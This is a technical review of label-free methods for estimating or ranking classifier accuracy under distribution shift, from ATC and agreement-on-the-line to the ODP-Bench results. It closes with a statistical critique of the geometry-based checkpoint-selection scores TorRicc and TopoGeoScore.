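ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its 14-point error on Living-17 is too large for most uses. Living-17 keeps the same classes but tests on subtypes that were missing from training, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others.

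Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple case of shortcut learning, where one feature always indicates the class and a second, the shortcut, usually does. Suppose the shortcut is right on 90% of source examples, and the model gets all of these right with high confidence. On the other 10%, the two features conflict and the model is right 60% of the time, so source accuracy is 96%. ATC sets the threshold so that 4% of source examples, all of them conflicting, fall below it. That is 40% of the conflicting examples, so if conflicts rise to half of the data, ATC correctly predicts a 20% error rate.

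The result depends on conflicts making the model less confident and on the reliable feature keeping the same range of values. If that range shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Agreement on the line

On many shifts, shifted accuracy follows a straight line when plotted against source accuracy on the probit scale, but fitting that line requires labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without them. Two networks agree on an example if they give it the same label, whether or not that label is right. The simplest form of their method is:

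1. Take many networks and measure how often pairs of them agree on source data and on shifted data.
2. Convert both agreement rates with the probit function and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Use the same line for accuracy: estimated shifted accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

Step 3 works only if the agreement line and the accuracy line are nearly the same. In this table, the last two columns come from putting a source accuracy of 95% into the published lines:

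| Shift | R² of agreement line | Estimate from agreement line | Value on accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.996 | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C snow | 0.974 | 84.0% | 83.3% |

Baek and colleagues report that their full method has an average error of at most two points where the pattern holds. Without labels, a researcher can also check how well the agreement line fits, and a poor fit is a sign that the estimates may be unreliable. On the hospital images of Camelyon17, where source accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly, the agreement line also fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.23.

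The agreement line can fit well and still give an inaccurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2 it fits almost perfectly, but it overestimates shifted accuracy by four points at 95% source accuracy.

The method also needs a large collection of neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the accuracy line on foggy CIFAR-10 images, but their agreement followed a different line. Baek and colleagues found the match between the accuracy and agreement lines in neural networks surprising, and earlier theory about agreement doesn't explain it.

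### Projection norm and MaNo

Some methods produce a score that should rise or fall with accuracy, rather than an estimate in percent. Projection norm (2022) trains a reference model on the shifted data, using the original model's predictions as labels. The score is the distance between the two models, and Baek and colleagues note that it has shown a strong linear correlation with shifted accuracy. The method requires an extra round of training for each model.

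MaNo needs no extra training. It converts each example's logits into proportions q that add up to 1, using either the softmax exponential or a gentler polynomial, depending on how far the model's predictions are from uniform on average. The score is:

MaNo = (average of q⁴ over all examples and classes)^(1/4)

With ten classes, the MaNo score is 0.1 if the model always gives every class the same probability and about 0.56 if it is always certain. The score therefore measures confidence, and a model that is certain and wrong gets a high score.

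### Why no method works on every shift

For any set of unlabeled images and a model's answers to them, the true labels could make every answer right or every answer wrong. A method that estimates accuracy from only the images and answers must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose half of the patients in the source data are ill, 90% of ill patients cough, and 30% of healthy patients do. A model that predicts illness whenever a patient coughs is right 80% of the time. The share of patients who cough is 60% in the source data and 78% in the shifted data.

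- Under covariate shift, the meaning of a cough stays the same. In the source data, 75% of coughing patients are ill and 87.5% of the others are healthy, so shifted accuracy is 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.8%.
- Under label shift, the share of ill patients has risen to 80%, and illness causes coughing as often as before. Shifted accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

Accuracy falls in the first case and rises in the second, though the unlabeled data are the same. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, shifted accuracy can be determined only when the source data, the unlabeled inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave a single possible P(y | x) for the shifted data.

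Each method therefore has to add an assumption:

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated on the shifted data |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy and average confidence fall by the same amount |
| ATC | The threshold that matches source accuracy also matches shifted accuracy |
| Agreement on the line | The agreement line is close to the accuracy line |
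| Projection norm | The distance to the reference model grows with the error rate |
| MaNo | More confident models, or more confident answers, are more accurate |

Nobody can fully check these assumptions without labels from the shifted data. The useful question is how often they hold on real shifts.

### ODP-Bench

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The datasets include CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C (at severity 5 only), as well as satellite images, wildlife photographs, medical images, drawings and two sets of online text. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

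Many earlier papers ranked only models with the same design and often reported correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues ranked models with different designs together, which is harder and closer to how people choose between models in practice.

The table shows five of the methods. Nuclear norm sums the singular values of a matrix of the model's predicted probabilities, with one row per example. The sum is high when the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. COTT measures how far the predictions on shifted data are from the source label frequencies, then applies a threshold to the result.

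| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
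| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.33 | −0.47 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19, COTT on 18, nuclear norm on 7 and MaNo on 4.

Yu and colleagues' conclusion that current methods handle synthetic corruptions well but generally fail on natural shifts is roughly right for the methods as a group, but too simple for the best ones. ATC, agreement and COTT ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a natural shift. Only two of the ten methods were effective on corrupted images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, while nine were effective on NICO++, where the backgrounds change. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods did well on NICO++ because it mostly changes the inputs rather than the relation between inputs and labels.

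The published averages can also mislead. On CIFAR-10-C, the ten methods have an average correlation of 0.75, but nine of them average 0.92. The tenth, based on a measure called energy, has a correlation of −0.83, so it would rank those models well if its sign were reversed.

The worst failures were on the last three rows, where the test set is a subgroup that contradicts a misleading pattern in the training data. In CelebA, most blond people in the training set are women, and the test images show blond men. Models tend to label them "not blond" with high confidence. COTT also ranks the models almost backwards, because all the test images in such a subgroup have the same correct label. The more accurate a model is, the further its predictions are from the source label frequencies.

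Small subgroups alone don't cause these failures. Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs and artwork, where no misleading pattern separates the groups. ATC's correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

On one split of NICO++, the correlation between ATC's estimates and actual accuracy was 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. Eight of those ten were among the ten best, so ATC produced a good shortlist but ranked the models within it much less reliably.

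### Good estimates and good rankings

Estimating a model's accuracy and ranking several models are different tasks. Three invented models show how a method can do well at one and badly at the other:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shifted accuracy | 70% | 71% | 72% | – | – |
| Method 1 | 72% | 71% | 70% | 1.3 points | −1 |
| Method 2 | 45% | 46% | 47% | 25 points | 1 |

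Method 1 is useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy, and method 2 for choosing between models.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, similarly separated two tasks. They first compared each method's score with true accuracy for one model at a time over many test sets. They then ranked many models on one test set at a time.

ATC did well on the first task for three CIFAR-10 networks, with an average R² of 0.90. But when Deng and colleagues used it to rank 65 networks on CIFAR-10 images with severe Gaussian noise, the Spearman correlation was only 0.22, compared with 0.05 for average confidence and 0.94 for nuclear norm. This may be because a single network tends to become less confident as images get harder, while different networks can be overconfident by very different amounts on the same noisy images. ODP-Bench's correlation of 0.95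 for ATC covers all of CIFAR-10-C, so it doesn't show how well ATC does on one severe corruption.

Deng and colleagues, who had earlier proposed nuclear norm for this purpose, found it the best ranking method overall, with an average correlation of 0.88. ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, reports very different results. On ImageNetV2, nuclear norm's correlation was 0.94 in the first study but 0.26 in ODP-Bench, while ATC's was 0.99 in both. The studies used different models: Deng and colleagues collected 180 ImageNet models and 90 that learned from images and text, and Yu and colleagues used 109 from one software library. Neither study shows which difference matters, so a correlation from one collection of models may not carry over to another.

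Nuclear norm is also higher when predictions are more varied, which makes sense as a sign of accuracy only if the true labels are varied too. Deng and colleagues found that it became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one. Average confidence was less affected by this imbalance.

### ALSA and citation graphs

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, provide the main evidence on graphs. Their method uses the logits directly, because softmax discards some of the information in them. It places "anchors" among the logits of labeled source examples. Each anchor i has a position a(i), a strength p(i) and a value v(i) that controls how quickly its influence fades:

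influence on z = Σ p(i) · exp(−v(i)² · d(z, a(i))²)

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−influence))

Here d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of logits. If the total influence is 2, the probability is 88%. Liu and colleagues fit the anchors to the model's right and wrong answers on source data, then average the probabilities over the shifted examples. If an example is too far from the anchors, they replace its probability with that of a random guess. The method assumes that answers with the same logits are right equally often before and after the shift.

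ALSA didn't beat ATC on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10.1, ALSA's average error was 1.22 points and ATC's was 1.27, a tie given the variation between three training runs. ATC's error was lower on CIFAR-10-C (2.28 points against 4.18) and ImageNetV2 (0.75 against 3.22). The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on a deliberately unbalanced dataset, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from Garg and colleagues.

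On OGBN-Arxiv, Liu and colleagues trained four types of GNN on papers from before 2011, used papers from 2012 to 2014 as labeled source data, and estimated accuracy for each year from 2015 to 2020. The correlation in this table is Pearson's, between estimated and true accuracy across years:

| Network | Method | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Average confidence | 1.61 points | 0.96 |
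| GCN | ATC | 19.76 points | 0.95 |
| GCN | ALSA | 0.99 points | 0.97 |
| GraphSAGE | ATC | 25.31 points | 0.98 |
| GIN | Average confidence | 30.09 points | 0.85 |
| GIN | ALSA | 2.14 points | 0.46 |

ATC's estimates tracked changes in GraphSAGE's accuracy almost perfectly but were off by 25 points on average. For GIN, ALSA's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than those from average confidence, but they tracked changes in accuracy less well. GNNEvaluator, a method designed for graphs, had an average error of 11 points and a correlation of −0.23.

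These results are promising for ALSA, but they come from one study with one split. They also compare years for a single network, so they don't show whether ALSA can rank different GNNs or checkpoints. Liu and colleagues argue that shifts over time are likely to be close to covariate shift, but Zhu and colleagues attributed other methods' failures on the same graph to a change in the relation between features and subjects. If that relation changes enough, the same logits will no longer correspond to the same chance of being right.

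### Sentence pairs like those in HANS

There is even less evidence for HANS, since none of these five studies reports results on it. The closest text results are for Amazon reviews by new writers and online comments about different demographic groups. In ODP-Bench, ATC and agreement both ranked models fairly well on these datasets, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 for ATC and 0.81 and 0.82 for agreement. Unlike HANS, though, neither dataset was designed to make particular shortcuts fail.

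HANS could mislead most of these methods. Suppose several models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" to every HANS pair with 98% confidence. Average confidence then estimates 98% accuracy, and ATC estimates 100% if its threshold is below 0.98. The models also agree on every pair, but their true accuracy is 50%. Nuclear norm would reflect that all the answers are the same, but correct answers would also all be the same on a set where every pair was an entailment.

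HANS differs from the shortcut example in which ATC succeeds. In that example, a conflict between features lowers the model's confidence, but a model that ignores word order may detect no conflict in HANS. CelebA, where models make confident mistakes, is a closer comparison, and none of ODP-Bench's ten methods was effective on it.

The 100 BERT runs that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained would make a good direct test of methods for estimating shifted accuracy without labels, because the runs' accuracy varies widely on HANS but hardly at all on MNLI.

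## Choosing a checkpoint from source data alone

ATC and the other methods for estimating shifted accuracy need unlabeled examples of the shifted data, which are sometimes unavailable. For example, a hospital may have to choose between checkpoints before its new scanner arrives. Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors try to choose checkpoints using only labeled source data.

Hazratian and Zia (2026) introduced TorRicc in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* and tested it on images. Hazratian and colleagues then extended it to TopoGeoScore, which they ran on all five test sets. Both methods measure how a network arranges examples of the same class internally. Hazratian and Zia expect a robust network to keep each class in a compact, regular cloud, so that a small change to an image leaves it among its usual neighbours.

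### Measuring the shape of a class

TopoGeoScore starts by building a graph for each class:

1. Run held-out source examples through the checkpoint and record each one's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the last layer. Scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Take 100 examples of the class and link two of them if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours.
3. Give each link a weight of exp(−d² / (σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between the two examples and σ₁ and σ₂ are their distances to their own tenth neighbours.

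It then computes three kinds of measure on each graph and averages them over the classes. One is the log-determinant of the graph's normalised Laplacian, which the authors call torsion:

L = I − D^(−1/2) · W · D^(−1/2)

log-determinant = Σ ln λ, over the positive eigenvalues λ of L

W contains the link weights, D contains the total weight of each example's links, and I is the identity matrix. More alternative routes between examples tend to raise the log-determinant. Three points in a chain, with links of weight 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 2 and a log-determinant of ln 1 + ln 2 = 0.69. Linking the two ends makes a triangle with eigenvalues of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 and raises the log-determinant to 0.81. The authors interpret a high value as a tangled class.

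Ollivier-Ricci curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked examples:

curvature = 1 − W₁ / d

Here W₁ is the average distance needed to move one example's neighbourhood onto the other's. If the examples are 1 apart, the curvature is 0.4 when W₁ is 0.6 and −0.5 when W₁ is 1.5. Higher curvature means neighbours of one example also tend to be close to the other.

The topological measures link nearby examples and count the separate pieces and loops that result. Four examples linked in a square form one loop. Adding a diagonal splits the square into two triangles, which the method treats as filled, so no loop remains. Persistent homology repeats this count while gradually raising the maximum distance for linking two examples, and records the range of distances over which each piece or loop lasts.

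TopoGeoScore combines the measures after standardising them across the checkpoints under comparison. With T for the log-determinant, κ for average curvature and Ω for the topological measures, the score is:

s = w₁T − w₂κ + w₃Ω + w₄Δ + w₅ΩΔ, where Δ = |T + κ|

A lower score should mean a more robust checkpoint. Δ is zero when a low log-determinant comes with equally high curvature, and grows when the two measures conflict. If all five weights are 1, a checkpoint with T = −1, κ = 1 and Ω = −0.5 scores −2.5, while one with T = −1, κ = −1 and Ω = 0.5 scores 3.5.

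The method learns the weights, which can't be negative, from altered copies of the embeddings and graphs:

loss = average of (s − s₊)² + average of max(0, 0.5 + s − s₋) + 0.001 · ‖w‖²

The score s₊ comes from a copy with a harmless change, such as a rotation or mild noise, and should stay close to s. The score s₋ comes from a copy with a destructive change, such as shuffled labels, and should be at least 0.5 higher. This loss does not include accuracy on shifted data, so only experiments can show whether the score predicts that accuracy.

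### The experiments

| Source and shifted data | Models | Number | Published Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | Checkpoints from one ResNet-18 run | 21 | −0.945 with shifted accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C | The same checkpoints | 21, at five severities | −0.641 with shifted accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2 | Checkpoints from fine-tuning one ConvNeXt-T | 6 | Strong, but positive for some single measures and negative for others |
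| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | Versions of ConvNeXt-T | 5 | 0.90 for four single measures |
| MNLI and HANS | Language models trained on MNLI | 5 | About −0.9 between single measures and the accuracy gap |
| OGBN-Arxiv, earlier and later papers | Checkpoints from two GCN runs | 2 × 21 | Up to 0.96 for single measures |

(ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network from 2022.) Hazratian and colleagues report correlations for the combined score only in the first two rows. The other rows give results for single measures, so these results support the general idea more than the finished method.

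A correlation of −0.945 over 21 checkpoints is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could arise because the geometry predicts robustness, or because the score and the accuracy both change steadily during training.

### Taking the last checkpoint

The best checkpoint on CIFAR-10.1 was the last one. Hazratian and Zia published the epoch that each rule selected, and Hazratian and colleagues report the same accuracies for the same rules, almost certainly from the same run:

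| Selection rule | Correlation with shifted accuracy | Epoch selected | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant alone | −0.913 | 199 | 89.75% |
| Curvature alone | +0.527 | 60 | 71.25% |
| Log-determinant minus curvature | −0.588 | 160 | 86.25% |
| TopoGeoScore | −0.945 | not stated | 89.75% |
| Last checkpoint | – | 199 | 89.75% |
| Oracle selection | – | 199 | 89.75% |

Taking the last checkpoint would have tied with TopoGeoScore and beaten TorRicc's own combined score, in the third row, by 3.5 points. The tie probably extends to CIFAR-10-C. A source-only score doesn't depend on the shifted data, so the log-determinant must select epoch 199 there too, and TopoGeoScore's choice has the same accuracy as the log-determinant's at every severity.

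The published selection tables also omit the obvious rule of choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy. That rule would be hard to beat here, since Miller and colleagues found that checkpoints trained on CIFAR-10 fall almost exactly on the usual line relating source accuracy to shifted accuracy.

Two simple summaries of the embeddings also did as well as the graphs. Feature norm is the average length of the embeddings, and anisotropy measures how strongly they concentrate in a few directions. Hazratian and Zia report these correlations with shifted accuracy:

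| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy | +0.93 |
| Feature norm | −0.91 |
| Log-determinant | −0.88 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the Laplacian's eigenvalues) | +0.84 |
| Persistence of separate pieces | −0.70 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA (similarity between two sets of embeddings) | +0.11 |

These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that its geometric measures capture structure that norm-based measures miss. The graph measures also take 5 to 15 minutes per checkpoint on a data-centre GPU, whereas computing a feature norm takes little more than one pass through the validation images.

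### Training time and partial correlation

The OGBN-Arxiv experiment deals with training time directly. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what a third can explain. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization (2024)* computes it in two steps: regress each quantity on the third, then correlate what is left over. With one control z, this gives:

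partial correlation of x and y = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose a measure x has a correlation of 0.96 with shifted accuracy y, and both have a correlation of 0.98 with the epoch z. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is (0.96 − 0.98²) / (1 − 0.98²) = −0.0004 / 0.0396, or about −0.01. The measure therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of shifted accuracy based on the epoch number.

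Hazratian and colleagues found nearly the same thing on the citation graph. For each family of measures, they report the one with the strongest correlation after both controls:

| Measure | No control | Epoch | Validation accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat trace | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Log-determinant of the Hodge Laplacian (a version for links instead of points) | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
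| Persistence of separate pieces | +0.96 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Persistence of loops | +0.94 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.37 |

The correlation for separate pieces drops from +0.96 to −0.29. Hazratian and colleagues attribute the large uncontrolled correlations to training progress. They describe the trends within a single run as a consistency check rather than evidence for choosing between models or runs.

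The paper claims a remaining signal in the persistent-homology measures as a family, but the evidence for it is weak. For one run of 21 checkpoints, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a correlation of about 0.44 in either direction, and none of the four reaches that. (The paper marks 0.37, the one-sided threshold.) Pooling both runs would lower the threshold to about 0.3, but neighbouring checkpoints in a run are too alike to count as separate cases. Reporting the strongest measure in each family also favours high values.

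Anyone choosing a checkpoint already has its epoch and validation accuracy, so a new score is useful only if it adds to them. Controlling for validation accuracy is therefore reasonable, although the partial correlation would hide a real effect if better geometry is why a checkpoint does well on both source and shifted data.

The −0.945 on CIFAR-10.1 has no such correction, though it also comes from checkpoints along one training run. An earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, shows why this matters. It examined a topological measure that correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy. For most batch sizes, differences in learning rate could explain the correlation.

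### What five models can show

On ImageNet-C, the log-determinant and three measures of links and triangles each had a correlation of 0.90 with shifted accuracy, and the published p-value was 0.037. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings are unrelated, and is easy to calculate exactly for five models.

Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. With n = 5, Spearman's formula becomes 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of squared rank differences, so a correlation of 0.90 means that S is 2 and the rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. Four orders differ this way and one matches perfectly, so five orders have a correlation of at least 0.90. Another five have a correlation of −0.90 or below. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

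The published 0.037 matches the standard approximation based on the t-distribution. According to the documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, its Spearman p-values are accurate only above about 500 observations. The tutorial *Spearman correlation coefficient* recommends going through every possible pairing instead when there are few observations. Savicky's *pspearman* (2022), a package for the statistics language R, includes the exact distribution for up to 22 items, which covers both the five models and the 21 checkpoints.

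If the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, a one-sided test would give 5/120, or 0.042. The direction of the correlation is the bigger problem. On CIFAR-10.1, a lower log-determinant went with higher accuracy. Hazratian and colleagues describe the ImageNet-C result as a replication, but the published correlation there is positive, so a lower log-determinant went with lower accuracy. If the sign is right, choosing the model with the lowest log-determinant would have picked the worst or second-worst of the five.

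Trying more measures also makes a high correlation more likely to appear by chance. If a researcher tries ten unrelated measures on five models, the chance that at least one reaches a correlation of 0.90 in either direction is 1 − (110/120)¹⁰, or about 58%. The paper's measures overlap heavily, so the real chance is smaller, but the overlap also means that four correlations of 0.90 are not four separate confirmations. All four measures also had a correlation of 0.90 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they may add no information beyond it.

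The HANS results also come from only five models. In addition, the measures correlate strongly with the accuracy gap but more weakly, and sometimes inconsistently, with accuracy on HANS itself. The model with the smallest gap can still be the least accurate on HANS, so using a measure that predicts the gap may lead to the wrong choice.

### Counting 21 checkpoints as 105

For CIFAR-10-C, the paper pairs each of the 21 checkpoints' scores with that checkpoint's accuracy at each of five severities and calculates one correlation over all 105 pairs. The score comes from source data, so it is the same at every severity, and the 105 pairs contain only 21 scores, each used five times. The p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³ is far too small because it was calculated as if the pairs were independent.

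Pooling also lowers the correlation itself, because accuracy falls with severity and the score doesn't change. The separate results are much stronger than the pooled −0.641:

| Severity | Log-determinant | TopoGeoScore | Accuracy of the checkpoint both select | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.904 | −0.956 | 92.54% | 92.54% |
| 2 | −0.912 | −0.939 | 88.44% | 88.45% |
| 3 | −0.921 | −0.940 | 83.95% | 84.08% |
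| 4 | −0.934 | −0.925 | 79.97% | 80.18% |
| 5 | −0.905 | −0.862 | 70.55% | 70.97% |

The selected checkpoint is within half a point of the best at every severity. TopoGeoScore never selects a better checkpoint than the log-determinant does, and at the two highest severities it ranks the full set of checkpoints slightly less accurately.

The pooled data may also have produced a misleading ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. Hazratian and colleagues conclude that the part of the loss that keeps scores stable under harmless changes is critical, because removing it lowered the selected checkpoint's accuracy from 92.536% to 70.546%. But the checkpoint that the full method selects has exactly these accuracies at severity 1 and severity 5, respectively.

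Most likely, both versions picked the same checkpoint, but the program broke the tie between that checkpoint's five identical scores differently. The 22-point drop would then be the difference between mild and severe corruption. The ranking supports this explanation, since the correlation was −0.645 without that part of the loss and −0.641 with it. The paper doesn't give the epoch each version selected, which would show whether this is right.

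### Conflicts within and between the papers

Hazratian and Zia report that the correlations for the log-determinant and curvature strengthen steadily as corruption becomes more severe. They argue that severe shifts expose weaknesses in a network's geometry that mild ones do not. In the later paper, both correlations strengthen up to severity 4 and then weaken, and TopoGeoScore's correlation is weakest at severity 5. The differences for the single measures are small given only 21 checkpoints, so the safest reading is that severity has no clear effect on their correlations.

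The papers also report different results when the class labels are shuffled before building the graphs. Hazratian and Zia predicted that shuffling would push the correlations towards zero, because the graphs would no longer follow the real classes, and they report that the correlations collapse or reverse. In the later paper, the correlations largely persist under shuffled labels and collapse only when the features or the links are scrambled. If that is right, the measures can track accuracy without the real classes, and a general change in the embeddings during training, such as a change in anisotropy, could explain the correlations instead.

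Some of the log-determinants that Hazratian and Zia report can't be correct as described. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian add up to the number of points, and ln λ is never more than λ − 1, so the log-determinant can't exceed the number of separate pieces in the graph. They report values of 499 with ten neighbours and 1,002 with 15. If their formula is right, another column of the same table implies fewer than 300 points per class, too few for 499 pieces. The values probably come from the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W, whose eigenvalues grow as links are added, so they would depend partly on the number and strength of the links.

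The same paper also gives a p-value that is far too small, 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, for the log-determinant's correlation of −0.88. The later paper gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a correlation of −0.881 over 21 checkpoints. Other rows of the earlier paper's table are consistent with 21 checkpoints, so a different number of checkpoints can't explain the difference.

Tiny-ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of TinyImageNet, could have been the most informative test of selection, because its best checkpoint was from epoch 40 rather than the last epoch. Selecting by log-determinant gave epoch 20, which reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for the best checkpoint. But Hazratian and Zia say they used the same checkpoints and CIFAR-10 embeddings as before, so this method should have given epoch 199 again. The table must come from a different run or different embeddings, and it doesn't include the last checkpoint's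 accuracy.

### The limits of a source-only score

Hazratian and colleagues compared so few models on ImageNet-C, HANS and OGBN-Arxiv that they present those results as evidence that the idea may transfer, not as full validation. They acknowledge that their theorems show the measures barely change under small changes to the embeddings, but don't show that source geometry determines accuracy under shift. They warn that a good score is not a guarantee, because the source data may contain no sign of a shift.

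A source-only score ranks two checkpoints in the same order for every shift, but which checkpoint is better can depend on the shift. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network, for example, beat an ordinary one on noise but not on fog. At best, such a score can predict average performance over a specified range of shifts.

### Geometry across many models

Comparing separately trained models avoids the problem of a shared training run. Raju (2026) did this with 170 pretrained vision models in *Geometric Stability*. His measure splits the features of an embedding into two random halves and uses each half to calculate the distance between every pair of images. It then takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances and averages this over 30 random splits. A high value means that largely the same pairs of images are close together in both halves.

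Raju tested whether this stability, measured on clean images, predicts robustness to the 19 corruptions at severity 5. He measured robustness by how much corruption lowered LogME, an estimate of how well a simple classifier would do with the model's features. He controlled for clean LogME because models that start with a higher score can fall further. If stability predicted robustness, its partial correlation with the fall would be negative.

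| Corrupted data | Partial correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.26 | +0.08 to +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100-C | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.27 |

The CIFAR-10-C result has the opposite sign from the one expected, and the CIFAR-100-C result is close to zero. Raju concludes that there is no consistent link and that stability should not serve as a general robustness score.

This doesn't refute TopoGeoScore, because the two methods measure different things. Rotating all the embeddings together preserves every distance, so the graphs don't change, but in one of Raju's examples it reduced stability from 0.903 to almost zero. But his study shows that a plausible geometric property can fail to predict robustness once the comparison covers many models and controls for their quality on clean data.

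Comparisons between models also provide evidence for using source geometry. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, 2026) reports that lower values of two properties of the source embeddings predicted lower shifted accuracy across different architectures, optimisers and datasets. The properties are the effective number of dimensions that each class occupies and a measure called utility. For models pretrained on ImageNet, these patterns predicted performance on new data more reliably than source accuracy did. The TorRicc and TopoGeoScore selection tables lack this comparison with source accuracy. Chou's result makes source geometry worth pursuing even if the log-determinant turns out to track only training time.

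### A fairer test

A fair test of TopoGeoScore would compare it with rules that need almost no computation: taking the last checkpoint, taking the one with the highest source accuracy, or ranking checkpoints by feature norm or anisotropy. The researchers would choose the measure, and decide whether higher or lower values count as better, before looking at accuracy on shifted data. Otherwise, they could count both a negative correlation on CIFAR-10.1 and a positive one on ImageNet-C as successes.

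The models should come from separate training runs of equal length, so that training time can't explain the result. About 50 runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at the 5% significance level. If the researchers evaluate each run at several checkpoints or severities, the statistical test should shuffle whole runs, because results from the same run aren't independent.

The 100 BERT runs described earlier would suit this test too. Researchers could divide them into 20 groups of five and have each rule choose one run per group. Random choice would give an average accuracy of about 28% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Oracle selection, which picks the best run in each group, would give about 42% if the accuracies follow a bell curve. A rule whose chosen runs averaged 35% would be clearly better than chance and would achieve half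 of the possible gain.
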